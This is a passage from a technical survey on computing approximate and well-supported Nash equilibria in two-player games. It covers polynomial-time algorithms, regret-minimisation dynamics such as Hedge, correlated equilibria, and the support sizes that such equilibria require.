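No cell gives both players at least 1/3, so the algorithm goes on to the zero-sum game. There, Top gives the row player −0.335 against Left and 0.335 against Right, and Bottom always gives 0. In one solution, the row player always plays Bottom and the column player mixes evenly. Against that mix in the original game, Top gives the row player 0.665 and Bottom gives 0, a gap of 0.665. (Top, Left) is an exact equilibrium, but the first step misses it because the row player's payoff there is 0.33, slightly below 1/3.

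Both columns earn 0 against Bottom, so the column player can move all of the probability from Right to Left without losing any payoff. This lowers both Top's payoff and Bottom's gap to 0.33. Fearnley and colleagues call this shifting probabilities. Both players can shift at once without interfering with each other.

Shifting fails if the game also has a row that mirrors Top, paying (1, 0.33) against Left and (0.33, 1) against Right, because any shift that makes one of the two rows less attractive makes the other more attractive. But these two rows and two columns form a game like matching pennies. If both players mix evenly over them, each earns 0.665, and here the result is an exact equilibrium.

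Fearnley and colleagues combine the two ideas in an algorithm with three procedures. It finds the best pair of single actions, then the best profile in which each player uses at most two actions, and finally the best probabilities on the supports that the 2/3 algorithm returns. The last two procedures solve the pair of linear programs that choose probabilities for given supports. Whenever the first two procedures do badly, in any row that causes trouble for the third, about half of the column player's probability is on columns that pay the row player almost 1 and the column player about 1/3, and about half is on columns where these payoffs are swapped. A computer-assisted proof then shows that some shift of probability lowers every row's payoff far enough.

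The resulting guarantee is about 0.6608, an improvement of 0.006. With 100 actions per player, the search covers about 24.5 million pairs of two-action supports and requires two linear programs for each pair.

Czumaj, Deligkas and colleagues later lowered ε to 0.6528. They replaced the single zero-sum game with two, one for each player's payoffs, and added both a matching pennies step and a step that shifts probabilities. Deligkas and colleagues note that shifting probabilities has a natural limit at 1/2, so improving these algorithms would not have lowered ε below 1/2.

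### One half from two zero-sum games

Deligkas and colleagues reached 1/2 with a simpler algorithm, which starts from the same two zero-sum games. In the first, the row player tries to maximise their payoff from R and the column player tries to minimise it. If (x\*, y\*) is the solution, the row player gets at least their security level, v_r, by playing x\*, whatever the column player does, and no row earns more than v_r against y\*.

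The second game does the same for the column player's payoffs. In its solution (x̂, ŷ), the strategy ŷ guarantees the column player their security level, v_c, and no column earns more than v_c against x̂. We assume v_r is at least v_c; otherwise, the two players exchange roles in what follows.

*Both levels are low.* If v_r is at most 1/2, then v_c is too. The row player uses x̂ and the column player uses y\*. The best row earns at most 1/2 against y\* and the best column earns at most 1/2 against x̂, so no gap exceeds 1/2.

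*One player's payoffs can be capped while the other plays best responses.* Suppose v_r is above 1/2. The column player keeps y\*. Every row in the support of x\* is a best response to y\*, so the row player can mix those rows in any proportions without creating a gap. The algorithm solves a set of linear inequalities to look for a mixture x' of these rows against which no column earns more than 1/2. If x' exists, the columns in the support of y\* have gaps of at most 1/2, and (x', y\*) is a 1/2-WSNE.

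*Both players can do well.* If there is no such mixture, consider a smaller game in which the row player may use only the rows in the support of x\*, while the column player may use every column. In any exact equilibrium of this smaller game, both players earn more than 1/2:

- The row player could always play x\*, which guarantees v_r, and v_r is above 1/2.
- No mixture of the remaining rows holds every column to 1/2. By the minimax theorem, the column player then has a strategy that earns more than 1/2 against all of these mixtures.

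Every action the players use in this equilibrium earns more than 1/2. The best response in the full game may be one of the rows left out of the smaller game, but it earns at most 1, so all gaps are below 1/2.

This proves that a suitable profile exists, but finding an exact equilibrium of the smaller game may be as hard as finding one in any other game. The algorithm therefore searches for an approximation with small support, which adds δ to the guarantee in this last case.

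### How large the last search is

Suppose someone knew the equilibrium of the smaller game and drew κ actions from each player's strategy, with repetition. They could then replace each strategy by the observed frequencies. A row that the equilibrium strategy uses earns the equilibrium payoff against the column player's original strategy. Against the sampled one, it earns an average of κ random payoffs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that this average falls short by more than δ is at most e^(−2κδ²). The lemma that Deligkas and colleagues use sets

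κ = 2 ln(1/δ)/δ²,

rounded up, and the chance is then at most δ⁴. At most 2κ sampled actions need checking, counting both players. For δ = 0.1, κ is 461, so the chance that any of them falls short is at most 922 × 0.0001, or about 9%. More than 90% of samples therefore work, and at least one suitable pair of sampled strategies must exist.

κ doesn't depend on the number of actions in the game. A sample meant to imitate an equilibrium closely would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of actions, because one would have to check that no unused action becomes much more attractive. Here unused actions need no such check, because they can earn at most 1. The lemma comes from *Approximate well-supported Nash equilibria in symmetric bimatrix games*, where it also led to a guarantee of 1/2 + δ for symmetric games in 2014.

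Since nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, the algorithm tries every pair of strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/κ. For n actions per player there are at most n^(2κ) such pairs. This is a polynomial in n for any fixed δ, but with δ = 0.1 the exponent is 922. Even a game with ten actions per player has an enormous number of candidates:

| δ | Guarantee | κ | Candidate strategies per player, ten actions |
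|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 45 | 5 × 10^9 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 169 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 461 | 3 × 10^18 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 2,397 | 7 × 10^24 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 92,104 | 1 × 10^39 |

The same game has only 1,023 possible supports per player, or about a million pairs. Solving a linear program for each pair would find an exact equilibrium. With 100 actions, there are about 10^30 supports per player and, at δ = 0.1, about 10^112 candidate strategies. The polynomial search has the shorter list only when the game has well over a thousand actions per player, and by then both lists are far too long to search.

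In practice, it makes more sense to keep the first two cases, since they need only linear programming, and replace the last search with a general method for finding an exact equilibrium, such as the Lemke–Howson algorithm. Any exact equilibrium of the smaller game is enough. The algorithm moves between candidate pairs of supports by exchanging one action at a time. It takes exponential time in the worst case but is often fast.

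Moving the dividing line between low and high payoffs can also shorten the search. If the line is at a instead of 1/2, the first two cases give gaps of at most a. In the last case, every action in use earns at least a − δ, so the gaps are at most 1 − a + δ. For a guarantee of 0.6, the published algorithm uses δ = 0.1 and samples of 461 actions. Moving the line to 0.6 gives the same guarantee with δ = 0.2 and samples of 81 actions. If each player has ten actions, that still leaves about 7 × 10^11 candidates per player.

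The same calculation shows why the algorithm gets no lower than 1/2. Lowering the line improves the first two cases and worsens the third, and these effects balance at 1/2 when δ is negligible. Deligkas and colleagues conjecture that polynomial-time algorithms can go below 1/2, but expect this to take new techniques. In October 2026, Jaillet and Farina still gave 1/2 as the best known guarantee for general games, and no lower one seems to have appeared by the end of November.

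### Both algorithms on the three-row game

Every cell of the three-row game pays 0 to at least one player, so the 2/3 algorithm goes straight to its zero-sum game. The row player's payoffs there are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **M** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **B** | −0.5 | 0 |

In the only solution, the row player mixes evenly between T and M, and the column player mixes evenly between L and R. Against the column player's mixture, T and M earn 0 and B earns −0.25. This profile is also the exact equilibrium of the original game, so an algorithm with a guarantee of 2/3 has returned a profile with no gap.

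For the 1/2 algorithm, the row player's zero-sum game has the solution x\* = (0.5, 0.5, 0), y\* = (0.5, 0.5), and v_r is 0.5. In the column player's game, the payoff from L is the combined probability of M and B, and the payoff from R is the probability of T. To hold both payoffs to 0.5, the row player must play T half the time but can split the other half between M and B in any way. So v_c is also 0.5, and the algorithm stops at its first case, returning y\* and any of these row strategies as x̂.

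A linear programming solver might return x̂ = (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives the exact equilibrium. It might also return x̂ = (0.5, 0, 0.5), in which case the row player uses the dominated row B half the time. T earns 0.5 and B earns 0, so B's gap is 0.5 and the row player's regret is 0.25. The profile is still a valid 1/2-WSNE, because the support condition allows B at ε = 0.5.

The method of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou produced the same row strategy, (0.5, 0, 0.5), from the starting row B. The column player always played L there, and B's gap was 1. Here the column player mixes evenly, which halves B's gap to 0.5. In both cases, dropping B afterwards doesn't help, because only T is left and L then has a gap of 1.

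It is better to choose x̂ more carefully. In the first case, any row strategy that holds every column to 1/2 keeps the guarantee, so a further linear program can pick the one that earns the most against y\*. In the three-row game, this program gives B zero probability and returns the exact equilibrium.

The algorithm with the weaker guarantee did better on this game because the constants describe only the worst case over all games. When the payoff table is known, anyone can compute a profile's actual gaps by multiplying the payoffs by the players' strategy probabilities, so there is no need to rely on the constants alone. Running both algorithms and keeping the profile whose largest gap is smaller takes little computation.

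### Either guarantee, and tables that are only partly known

Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński (2017) gave an algorithm for general games that returns either a 1/3-NE or a 1/2-WSNE, but the user cannot choose which. As Jaillet and Farina point out, this does not guarantee a regret of at most 1/3, because a 1/2-WSNE only ensures a regret of at most 1/2. Polynomial-time algorithms now exist for each guarantee separately, up to the extra δ. Running one of each on the same game gives two profiles, but neither is guaranteed to meet both bounds.

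Deligkas and colleagues also adapted their algorithm to a setting in which the payoff table is unknown at first. The algorithm can query a cell and learn both players' payoffs there, and the aim is to query far fewer than all n² cells. It works as follows:

1. Solve both zero-sum games approximately, with an existing method that needs on the order of n log n/ε⁴ queries for an error of ε.
2. Suppose v_r is the larger security level. Sample on the order of log n/ε² rows from x\*, and query every cell in those rows.
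3. Go through the three cases as before, but let the row player use only the sampled rows in the second and third.

The sampled rows replace the full support of x\*, which could contain every row. The errors add up to a guarantee of 1/2 + 3ε + δ.

With ε = δ = 0.05, this algorithm guarantees 0.7, which is weaker than the 2/3 algorithm's guarantee. Ignoring constant factors, it makes about 160,000 × n log n queries, so it saves queries over reading the whole table only when each player has more than about two million actions. The algorithm is also randomized, and its proven chance of success is at least (1 − n^(−1/8))²(1 − 2/n)⁴, which is about one third for n = 1,000. One can check the result of a run without further queries and repeat the run if it failed.

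The two zero-sum games can also be solved when each player knows only their own payoffs, because the first game involves only R and the second only C. Each player can solve one game alone and send the other player a strategy. Deligkas and colleagues find that a version of their algorithm needs on the order of n log n bits of communication. Nearly every step could use far less, but the last case seems to need an amount proportional to n.

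### What happened in experiments

The constants above are worst-case guarantees, and typical results can be much better. *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games* (Fearnley, Igwe and Savani, 2015) tested several approximation algorithms and two exact ones on games with up to 2,000 actions per player. The approximation algorithms included that of Tsaknakis and Spirakis and, for well-supported equilibria, the 2/3 algorithm and its 0.6608 refinement. The study predates the 1/2 algorithm.

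Most earlier studies had used GAMUT, a standard library of games, but almost all of its games have an equilibrium in which each player plays a single action. Such equilibria are easy to find, so the experimenters added several families of games that generally have none. In one of these, Colonel Blotto games, players divide their soldiers among several hills and win each hill where they have more than the opponent.

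With a limit of 15 minutes per game, the exact algorithms failed on most games with 1,000 actions per player, while the approximation algorithms easily handled games with 2,000. The algorithm of Tsaknakis and Spirakis often found a 0.01-NE or better, far below its guarantee of 0.3393, though on some of the new games it reached only 0.14. It was also usually the slowest, and with its strictest stopping rule it ran out of time on 17% of the instances.

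These results make pruning useful again, because the pruning lemma applies to the regret that an algorithm reaches on a given game. By the lemma's √(8δ) bound, a 0.01-NE becomes a 0.283-WSNE, which is better than any polynomial-time algorithm guarantees. The bound is below 1/2 whenever the regret is below 1/32, or about 0.031. On a game where the regret stays at 0.14, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore trivial, so one of the algorithms for well-supported equilibria is needed instead.

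The experimenters also searched for bad games with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters payoff tables and keeps those on which the tested algorithm does worst. For the algorithm of Tsaknakis and Spirakis, they found a game with five actions per player and a regret of 0.3385, close to the proven bound of 0.3393. For the algorithm that guarantees a 0.6608-WSNE, the worst game they found gave a 0.4799-WSNE. The experiment doesn't show whether the search missed much worse games or the algorithm's true guarantee is better than the proven one.

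The experiments also showed how payoff scaling can make a small ε easy to reach. Savani and von Stengel had constructed games on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponential time. These games contain a few very large payoffs, so after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, almost every payoff is close to 0. The instance with 30 actions per player then has a pair of pure strategies that is a well-supported equilibrium for ε = 1.63 × 10^−10, although the game is hard to solve exactly. Fearnley, Igwe and Savani therefore left these games out of their tests.

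## Well-supported equilibria from learning by regret minimisation

The algorithms in the previous section start from a payoff table. Players who don't have one can play the game many times and shift probability towards the actions that have given high payoffs. In a zero-sum game, this leads to an approximate equilibrium if both players keep their regret over all rounds low. But the usual learning rules give every action some probability, so the resulting strategies can have very low regret and still fail the support condition.

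### External regret and Hedge

Suppose the players use strategies x_t and y_t in round t, for T rounds. The row player's external regret per round is

max_i (1/T) Σ_t (Ry_t)_i − (1/T) Σ_t x_t'Ry_t,

which is the average payoff of the best single row in hindsight minus the average payoff earned. The column player's is the same with C in place of R. External regret can be negative, because a player who changes actions at the right moments may beat every fixed action.

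The best-known rule for keeping regret low is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. It plays each action with probability proportional to e^(ηG), where G is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η is a learning rate. In the first round all actions are equally likely. With η = 0.2, an action whose total is 10 below the highest is e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 times as likely to be played as the action with the highest total. The player needs to know what each of their own actions would have earned, but not the opponent's payoffs.

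With n actions and η = √(8 ln n/T), Hedge has external regret of at most √(ln n/(2T)) per round, whatever the opponent does. The proof tracks W, the sum of the weights e^(ηG) over all actions.

1. At the start every weight is 1, so W = n.
2. In a round where Hedge's mixed strategy earns u, W grows by a factor of at most e^(ηu + η²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.
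3. After T rounds, ln W is therefore at most ln n + η × (total earned) + η²T/8.
4. W is at least the weight of the best action, so ln W is at least η × (total of the best action).

Together these give a total regret of at most (ln n)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes the two terms equal, and dividing by T gives the bound. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the bound from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

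Setting this η requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, lets the rate fall over time and obtains √(ln n/T), which is larger by a factor of √2. Another textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), notes that the tighter analysis of Hedge matches a lower bound, so no rule does essentially better against an arbitrary opponent.

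### Average play in a zero-sum game

Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over the T rounds, and let a be the row player's average payoff. In the constant-sum form, the column player receives 1 minus the row player's payoff.

1. A row's average payoff over the rounds equals its payoff against ȳ, so the row player's external regret is max_i (Rȳ)_i − a.
2. In the same way, the column player's external regret is a − min_j (R'x̄)_j.
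3. The two add up to max_i (Rȳ)_i − min_j (R'x̄)_j.
4. At the profile (x̄, ȳ), the row player's regret is max_i (Rȳ)_i − x̄'Rȳ and the column player's is x̄'Rȳ − min_j (R'x̄)_j. These add up to the same total.

Neither regret in step 4 can be negative, so each is at most the total. The average strategies therefore form an ε-NE, where ε is the sum of the external regrets. In *Optimism Without Regularization*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) state the result for the difference in step 3, which they call the duality gap. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) used the analysis of a learning rule of this kind to give a simple proof of the minimax theorem.

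If both players use Hedge with n actions each, the sum of their average regrets is at most √(2 ln n/T), so 2 ln n/ε² rounds guarantee an ε-NE. With 10 actions each, 461 rounds guarantee a 0.1-NE.

### What the support condition costs

Hedge starts with equal probabilities, so its average strategy gives every action a probability of at least 1/(nT), which is 1/4,610 with 10 actions and 461 rounds. Every action is therefore in the support, and the largest gap in the support is the gap of the worst action in the whole game.

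A constant-sum variant of the three-row game shows this:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

With three actions, 220 rounds guarantee a 0.1-NE, and the learning rate is 0.2. The two columns earn the same for the column player as long as Top and Middle are equally likely, and Top and Middle earn the same for the row player as long as the columns are equally likely. The column player therefore mixes evenly throughout, so Top and Middle earn 0.5 in every round and Bottom earns 0. After t rounds, Hedge plays Bottom with probability 1/(1 + 2e^(0.1t)), which is 1/3 at the start, about 0.003 after 50 rounds and about 1.5 × 10^−10 in the last round.

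Bottom has probability 0.019 in the average profile. The row player's regret there is half of that, just under 0.01, and the column player's is zero. But Bottom's gap stays at 0.5 however many rounds they play, so the profile is a WSNE only for ε ≥ 0.5. Counting only the actions that the row player actually draws hardly helps, because Bottom is drawn about four times in 220 rounds, and at least once in more than 99% of runs.

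Pruning removes Bottom and leaves the exact equilibrium. Each player can prune without further information, because dividing an action's running total in Hedge by T gives its expected payoff against the opponent's average strategy.

In the worst case, though, pruning has to start from an (ε²/8)-NE, which raises the round count to 128 ln n/ε⁴. With 10 actions, a 0.1-WSNE then takes about 2.9 million rounds, 6,400 times as many as a 0.1-NE. The sharper analysis of proportional rescaling allows a starting regret of ε²/(4(1 + ε)), which lowers the count to about 890,000. Halving ε multiplies the rounds by about 16, compared with 4 for an ε-NE.

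Players who check the pruned profile's gaps as they go can often stop much earlier. In the example, 220 rounds were more than enough.

Optimistic learning rules, which count the latest round twice as a forecast of the next one, can reduce the number of rounds needed. Lazarsfeld and colleagues recall that when both players of a zero-sum game use a suitable optimistic rule, their total regret stays below a constant however long they play. If the two players' totals add up to at most K, the average profile after T rounds is a (K/T)-NE, so an ε-NE takes K/ε rounds and an ε-WSNE takes 8K/ε². The last row below uses K = 10 as an illustration.

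| | Rounds for a 0.1-NE | Rounds for a 0.1-WSNE by pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, 10 actions per player | 461 | 2.9 million |
| Combined total regret of at most 10 | 100 | 8,000 |

Pruning still squares the target, but the target now enters the round count only once.

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies players who see only noisy payoffs for the cells they play. Its algorithm eliminates a pair of actions once it is clear that the pair is not an ε-NE. When each player uses a single action, regret equals gap, so any pair that survives is well supported without pruning. However, the method searches only for equilibria in single actions, and many games, including the one above, have none.

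### Learning from payoff queries

Learning also lets an algorithm solve a zero-sum game without reading the whole table. In each round, the algorithm in Goldberg and Roth (2013), *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria*, draws one action for each player from weights much like Hedge's. It then queries every row against the drawn column and every column against the drawn row, about 2n cells per round. With high probability, it finds an ε-NE using on the order of n log n/ε² queries.

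For an ε-WSNE, Fearnley and Savani give a bound of order n log n/ε⁴. Their method has three steps:

1. Find an (ε²/24)-NE with Goldberg and Roth's algorithm.
2. Estimate every action's expected payoff to within ε²/24 by sampling.
3. Delete the actions whose estimated gap is above ε/4, and move their probability to the remaining actions.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the argument behind the pruning lemma still works with these estimates. Each estimated gap is off by at most ε²/12, and no surviving action has a gap above 5ε/6.

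Pruning does explain the exponent, since replacing ε by ε²/24 in n log n/ε² gives n log n/ε⁴. The sampling in step 2 is not responsible. The same argument goes through with estimates accurate only to ε/24, which cost on the order of n log n/ε² queries. (Deligkas and colleagues give the bound as n log n/ε² in their introduction, but their lemma and theorem have ε⁴.)

Step 1 takes about 41,000 n ln n/ε⁴ queries with the round count in Goldberg and Roth's algorithm. For ε = 0.1, this is fewer than the n² cells of the table only if each player has nearly ten billion actions or more.

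It isn't known whether ε⁴ is necessary. Fearnley and Savani prove that a randomised algorithm needs on the order of n² queries when ε is 1/(6n), but this rules out only exponents of ε below 1. They also show that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of n² queries for any constant ε below 1/2, so these savings in queries depend on randomness.

### General-sum games

The zero-sum proof works because the average payoff *a* cancels when the two external regrets are added. In a general-sum game the players have different average payoffs, which need not cancel. The argument can fail, as in the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

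| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

Suppose the players alternate between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). Each earns 0.75 on average. The row player's best fixed action, Top, would have earned 0.5, as would the column player's best fixed action, Right. Both players therefore have an external regret of −0.25.

Each player's average strategy is an even mixture. Against the column player's mixture, Top earns 0.5 and Bottom earns 0.25, so the row player has a regret of 0.125 and a largest gap of 0.25. The column player's figures are the same. The players always coordinate during play, but they would fail to coordinate half the time if they drew independently from their average strategies.

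This sequence is consistent with low regret, but Hedge need not produce it. If both players start with equal probabilities and use a small learning rate, Hedge approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each plays their preferred action with probability 2/3. Each player earns only 1/3 there, less than half of what alternating gives.

If each player's external regret per round is at most ε, the joint distribution of play is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium (ε-CCE). The joint distribution gives the probability of each pair of actions, averaged over all rounds. In an ε-CCE, neither player can gain more than ε on average by committing to one fixed action while the other keeps to the joint distribution. Alternating between the two pure equilibria in the Battle of the Sexes gives an exact CCE.

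A result of 2026 shows that players can reach such an equilibrium quickly. Optimistic Hedge multiplies each action's probability by e^(η(2u_t − u_(t−1))), where u_t is the action's payoff in round t, and then rescales. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves the following. For any number of players and any numbers of actions, there are constants η\* > 0 and C\*, depending only on those numbers. If all players use Optimistic Hedge with the same rate η ≤ η\* in any game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a player with d actions has a total external regret of at most

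ln d/η + C\*η

after any number of rounds. The joint distribution after T rounds is then an ε-CCE with ε equal to the largest of these totals divided by T.

The proof shows that η\* and C\* exist but doesn't give their values, so nobody can yet use the theorem to calculate the number of rounds needed. The best earlier bound for Optimistic Hedge grew with log T. Two modified algorithms from 2026 have constant bounds that depend explicitly on the size of the game, but Ha notes that they must solve a small optimisation or root-finding problem in each round.

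### Regret after being told what to play

The advice in a CCE can be very poor. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution and tells each player only their own action. Goldberg and Roth give the example of rock-paper-scissors where the mediator picks each of the three ties with equal probability. If a win pays 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, a player earns 0.5 on average by following the mediator and the same by always playing one fixed action, so this distribution is an exact CCE. But a player who is told "rock" knows that the opponent was told the same and can gain 0.5 by playing paper.

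The conditional regret of a recommended action is the most a player can gain by switching after hearing it. Swap regret is the average of the conditional regrets, weighted by how often the mediator recommends each action. In the example, external regret is 0 and swap regret is 0.5. A joint distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium, or ε-CE, if each player's swap regret is at most ε. Blum and Mansour's methods keep swap regret low, so players who use them approach a correlated equilibrium.

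Correlated equilibria can take longer to reach than coarse correlated equilibria. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that, in the worst case, an ε-correlated equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions per player must use on the order of log²N/ε⁴ different pairs of actions. Players who play one pair per round therefore need at least that many rounds. For an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, on the order of log N/ε² pairs are enough. Hart and Nisan (2013) prove in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that, with many players, reaching a correlated equilibrium efficiently requires both randomness and a tolerance for error.

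If the players choose independently, a recommendation tells a player nothing about the opponent. The conditional regret of an action is then its action gap, and swap regret is the probability-weighted average of the gaps, which is the player's ordinary regret. A bound on every conditional regret becomes a bound on every gap in the support:

| At most ε | Joint distribution | Independent strategies |
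|---|---|---|
| Gain from one fixed action | ε-CCE | ε-NE |
| Average gain over all recommendations (swap regret) | ε-CE | ε-NE |
| Gain after each recommendation | ε-WSCE | ε-WSNE |

Goldberg and Roth introduced the ε-well-supported correlated equilibrium (ε-WSCE) and point out that low regret doesn't guarantee one. An ε-correlated equilibrium (ε-CE) bounds only the average regret, so a recommendation made with probability p can have conditional regret up to ε/p. If an ε-CE is uniform over s action profiles, every recommendation that occurs has probability at least 1/s, so the distribution is an sε-WSCE.

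Pruning fails here, as they also note, and the following game shows why. Each player picks a number from 1 to 50. The row player gets 1 for matching the column player's number, and the column player gets 1 for picking a number one higher than the row player's. All other payoffs are 0. The mediator picks one of the 99 pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), up to (50, 50), with equal probability.

A column player who is told 1 knows that the row player was told 1 and gains 1 by switching to 2. Every other recommendation has a conditional regret of zero, because the opponent's number is equally likely to be either of two neighbouring numbers or the player is already doing as well as possible. The swap regret is therefore 1/99, about 0.01. But if the mediator stops recommending column 1, the pair (1, 1) disappears, and a row player who is told 1 knows that the column player has 2. That recommendation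 then has a conditional regret of 1, and deleting it creates the same problem for column 2. The deletions end only when (50, 50) is the one pair left.

When players randomise independently, an opponent's rare action has the same small probability whichever action the player is told to use. In a joint distribution, an action that is rare overall can have probability 1/2 after a particular recommendation, so removing it can change that recommendation completely.

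Goldberg and Roth measure the difference in payoff queries, for games with many players who have two actions each. For any constant ε below 1/2, the number of queries needed to find an ε-CE is proportional to the logarithm of the number of players. For every ε below 1, the number needed to find an ε-WSCE grows at least linearly with the number of players. In their hard games, each player's better action depends on what all earlier players do, and each query reveals the better action of fewer than two more players on average.

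### Learning a Nash equilibrium

Low regret naturally leads to correlated equilibria, and a large class of learning rules cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts their strategy without using the other players' payoffs, as in Hedge. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove that no deterministic uncoupled rule in which strategies change smoothly over time converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium.

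One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium everyone mixes evenly. A small change in player 3's payoffs changes player 1's equilibrium probability, say to 0.51, and leaves the other two players' probabilities at 0.5.

1. Suppose player 1 is at 0.51 and the others mix evenly. For some payoffs of player 3, this is the equilibrium, so player 1 must stay there.
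2. Player 1's rule can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay there in the original game, where 0.51 is wrong.
3. The same holds for the other players, so near the equilibrium nobody corrects their own deviation. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small deviations then grow.

This result does not apply to zero-sum games, because each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can find a pure equilibrium if one exists.

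In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove a result that doesn't assume rules are uncoupled. They give a two-player game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. No deterministic rule that stays fixed at every equilibrium can steadily draw all other profiles onto that loop, because the set of all profiles has no hole and so can't shrink continuously onto a loop. For certain games close to this one, they also rule out convergence to ε-NEs for some fixed ε, provided that the rule stays fixed at every ε-NE.

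Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Games whose equilibria form a loop are exceptional, and in almost all games the simple rule of moving straight towards one chosen equilibrium converges. However, someone must first compute that equilibrium. Their conjecture, which is still open, is that a rule that converges in every game and whose every step is easy to compute would make PPAD problems solvable in polynomial time, even if the rule took exponentially many steps to converge.

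Milionis and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover random rules. Players who move to a uniformly random profile in each round eventually reach an ε-NE, for any ε above zero, though it may take exponentially long. The same method doesn't find well-supported equilibria, because a random mixed strategy gives every action some probability. In the three-row game, row B always has a gap of at least 0.5, so the players would never reach an ε-WSNE with ε below 0.5 unless they pruned the profiles they found.

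## Limits: support size and computing time

If each player needed only a few actions, a computer could find a well-supported equilibrium quickly by trying every small set of rows with every small set of columns and solving two linear programs for each pair. Some games need many more actions. The time needed to find an equilibrium is a separate question, and the known limits on it depend on assumptions about PPAD that researchers had to re-examine in October 2026.

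### A logarithmic number of actions is enough

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) proved that every two-player game has an ε-NE in which each player uses on the order of (log n)/ε² actions, where n is the number of actions per player. They drew a random sample of actions from an exact equilibrium, and the same sample also gives an ε-WSNE.

Let (x\*, y\*) be an exact equilibrium, and let x' and y' be the action frequencies in samples of κ actions drawn from x\* and y\* respectively. The algorithm with a guarantee of 1/2 + δ uses the same kind of sample, but here we must also check the unused actions.

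1. Against y\*, every row in the support of x\* earns the best payoff, v, and no row earns more.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a row's payoff against y' misses its payoff against y\* by more than ε/2 in a given direction is at most e^(−κε²/2).
3. The sample works if no row rises above v + ε/2 and no row in the support of x\* falls below v − ε/2, and likewise for the columns. At most 4n things can go wrong. If κ is greater than 2 ln(4n)/ε², the chance that any of them does is below 1, so a sample that works must exist.
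4. Every row in the support of x' was drawn from x\*, so it earns at least v − ε/2, while no row earns more than v + ε/2. Its gap is at most ε.

The support condition does not require a larger sample, because the sample contains only actions that the exact equilibrium uses. Pruning an approximate equilibrium with small supports would instead require on the order of (log n)/ε⁴ actions.

Trying all pairs of strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/κ finds such a profile in time n^O(log n/ε²). This running time is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only as fast as log n. With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.5, κ is 67 and each player has about 10^107 candidate strategies, compared with 10^301 possible supports. With ε = 0.1, κ is 1,659, which is more than the number of actions, so the bound doesn't restrict the support.

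### What a fixed number of actions can guarantee

Two actions per player are enough for an ε-NE with ε = 1/2, by the method of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou. No larger fixed number guarantees a smaller ε, by an argument that Deng and colleagues trace to Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi. To rule out five actions, for example, the argument uses a game in which one player wins each cell and gets 1 while the other gets 0. For every five columns some row wins against all of them, and for every five rows some column wins against all of them. If both players use at most five actions, each therefore has a best response that earns 1. But their expected payoffs add up to 1, so one of them earns at most 1/2 and has a regret of at least 1/2.

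If a coin toss decides the winner in each cell of a table with 1,000 actions per player, the expected number of sets of five actions for which no single opposing action beats all five is about 0.27. Because this is below 1, some table has no such set. In that game, any ε-NE with ε below 1/2 requires at least one player to use six or more actions. The number needed grows with log n, where n is the number of actions per player.

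Well-supported equilibria can require much larger supports. *Large Supports are required for Well-Supported Nash Equilibria* (Anbalagan, Huang and colleagues, 2015) proves that for every fixed k and every ε below 1, there are games with no ε-WSNE in which both players use at most k actions.

| Actions allowed per player | Smallest ε guaranteed for an ε-NE | Smallest ε guaranteed for an ε-WSNE |
|---|---|---|
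| One | 1 | 1 |
| Any fixed number from two up | 1/2 | 1 |
| Order (log n)/ε² | any ε above 0 | any ε above 0 |

### Games as graphs

The proof uses win-lose games, in which every payoff is 0 or 1. A directed graph represents each game, with a point for every row and column. An action "beats" each opposing action against which it earns 1, and an arrow points from it to each action it beats. Both players can win in the same cell, and then its row and column beat each other. In the three-row game, T beats L, L beats M, M beats R and R beats T, forming a cycle of four arrows. Row B has no outgoing arrows.

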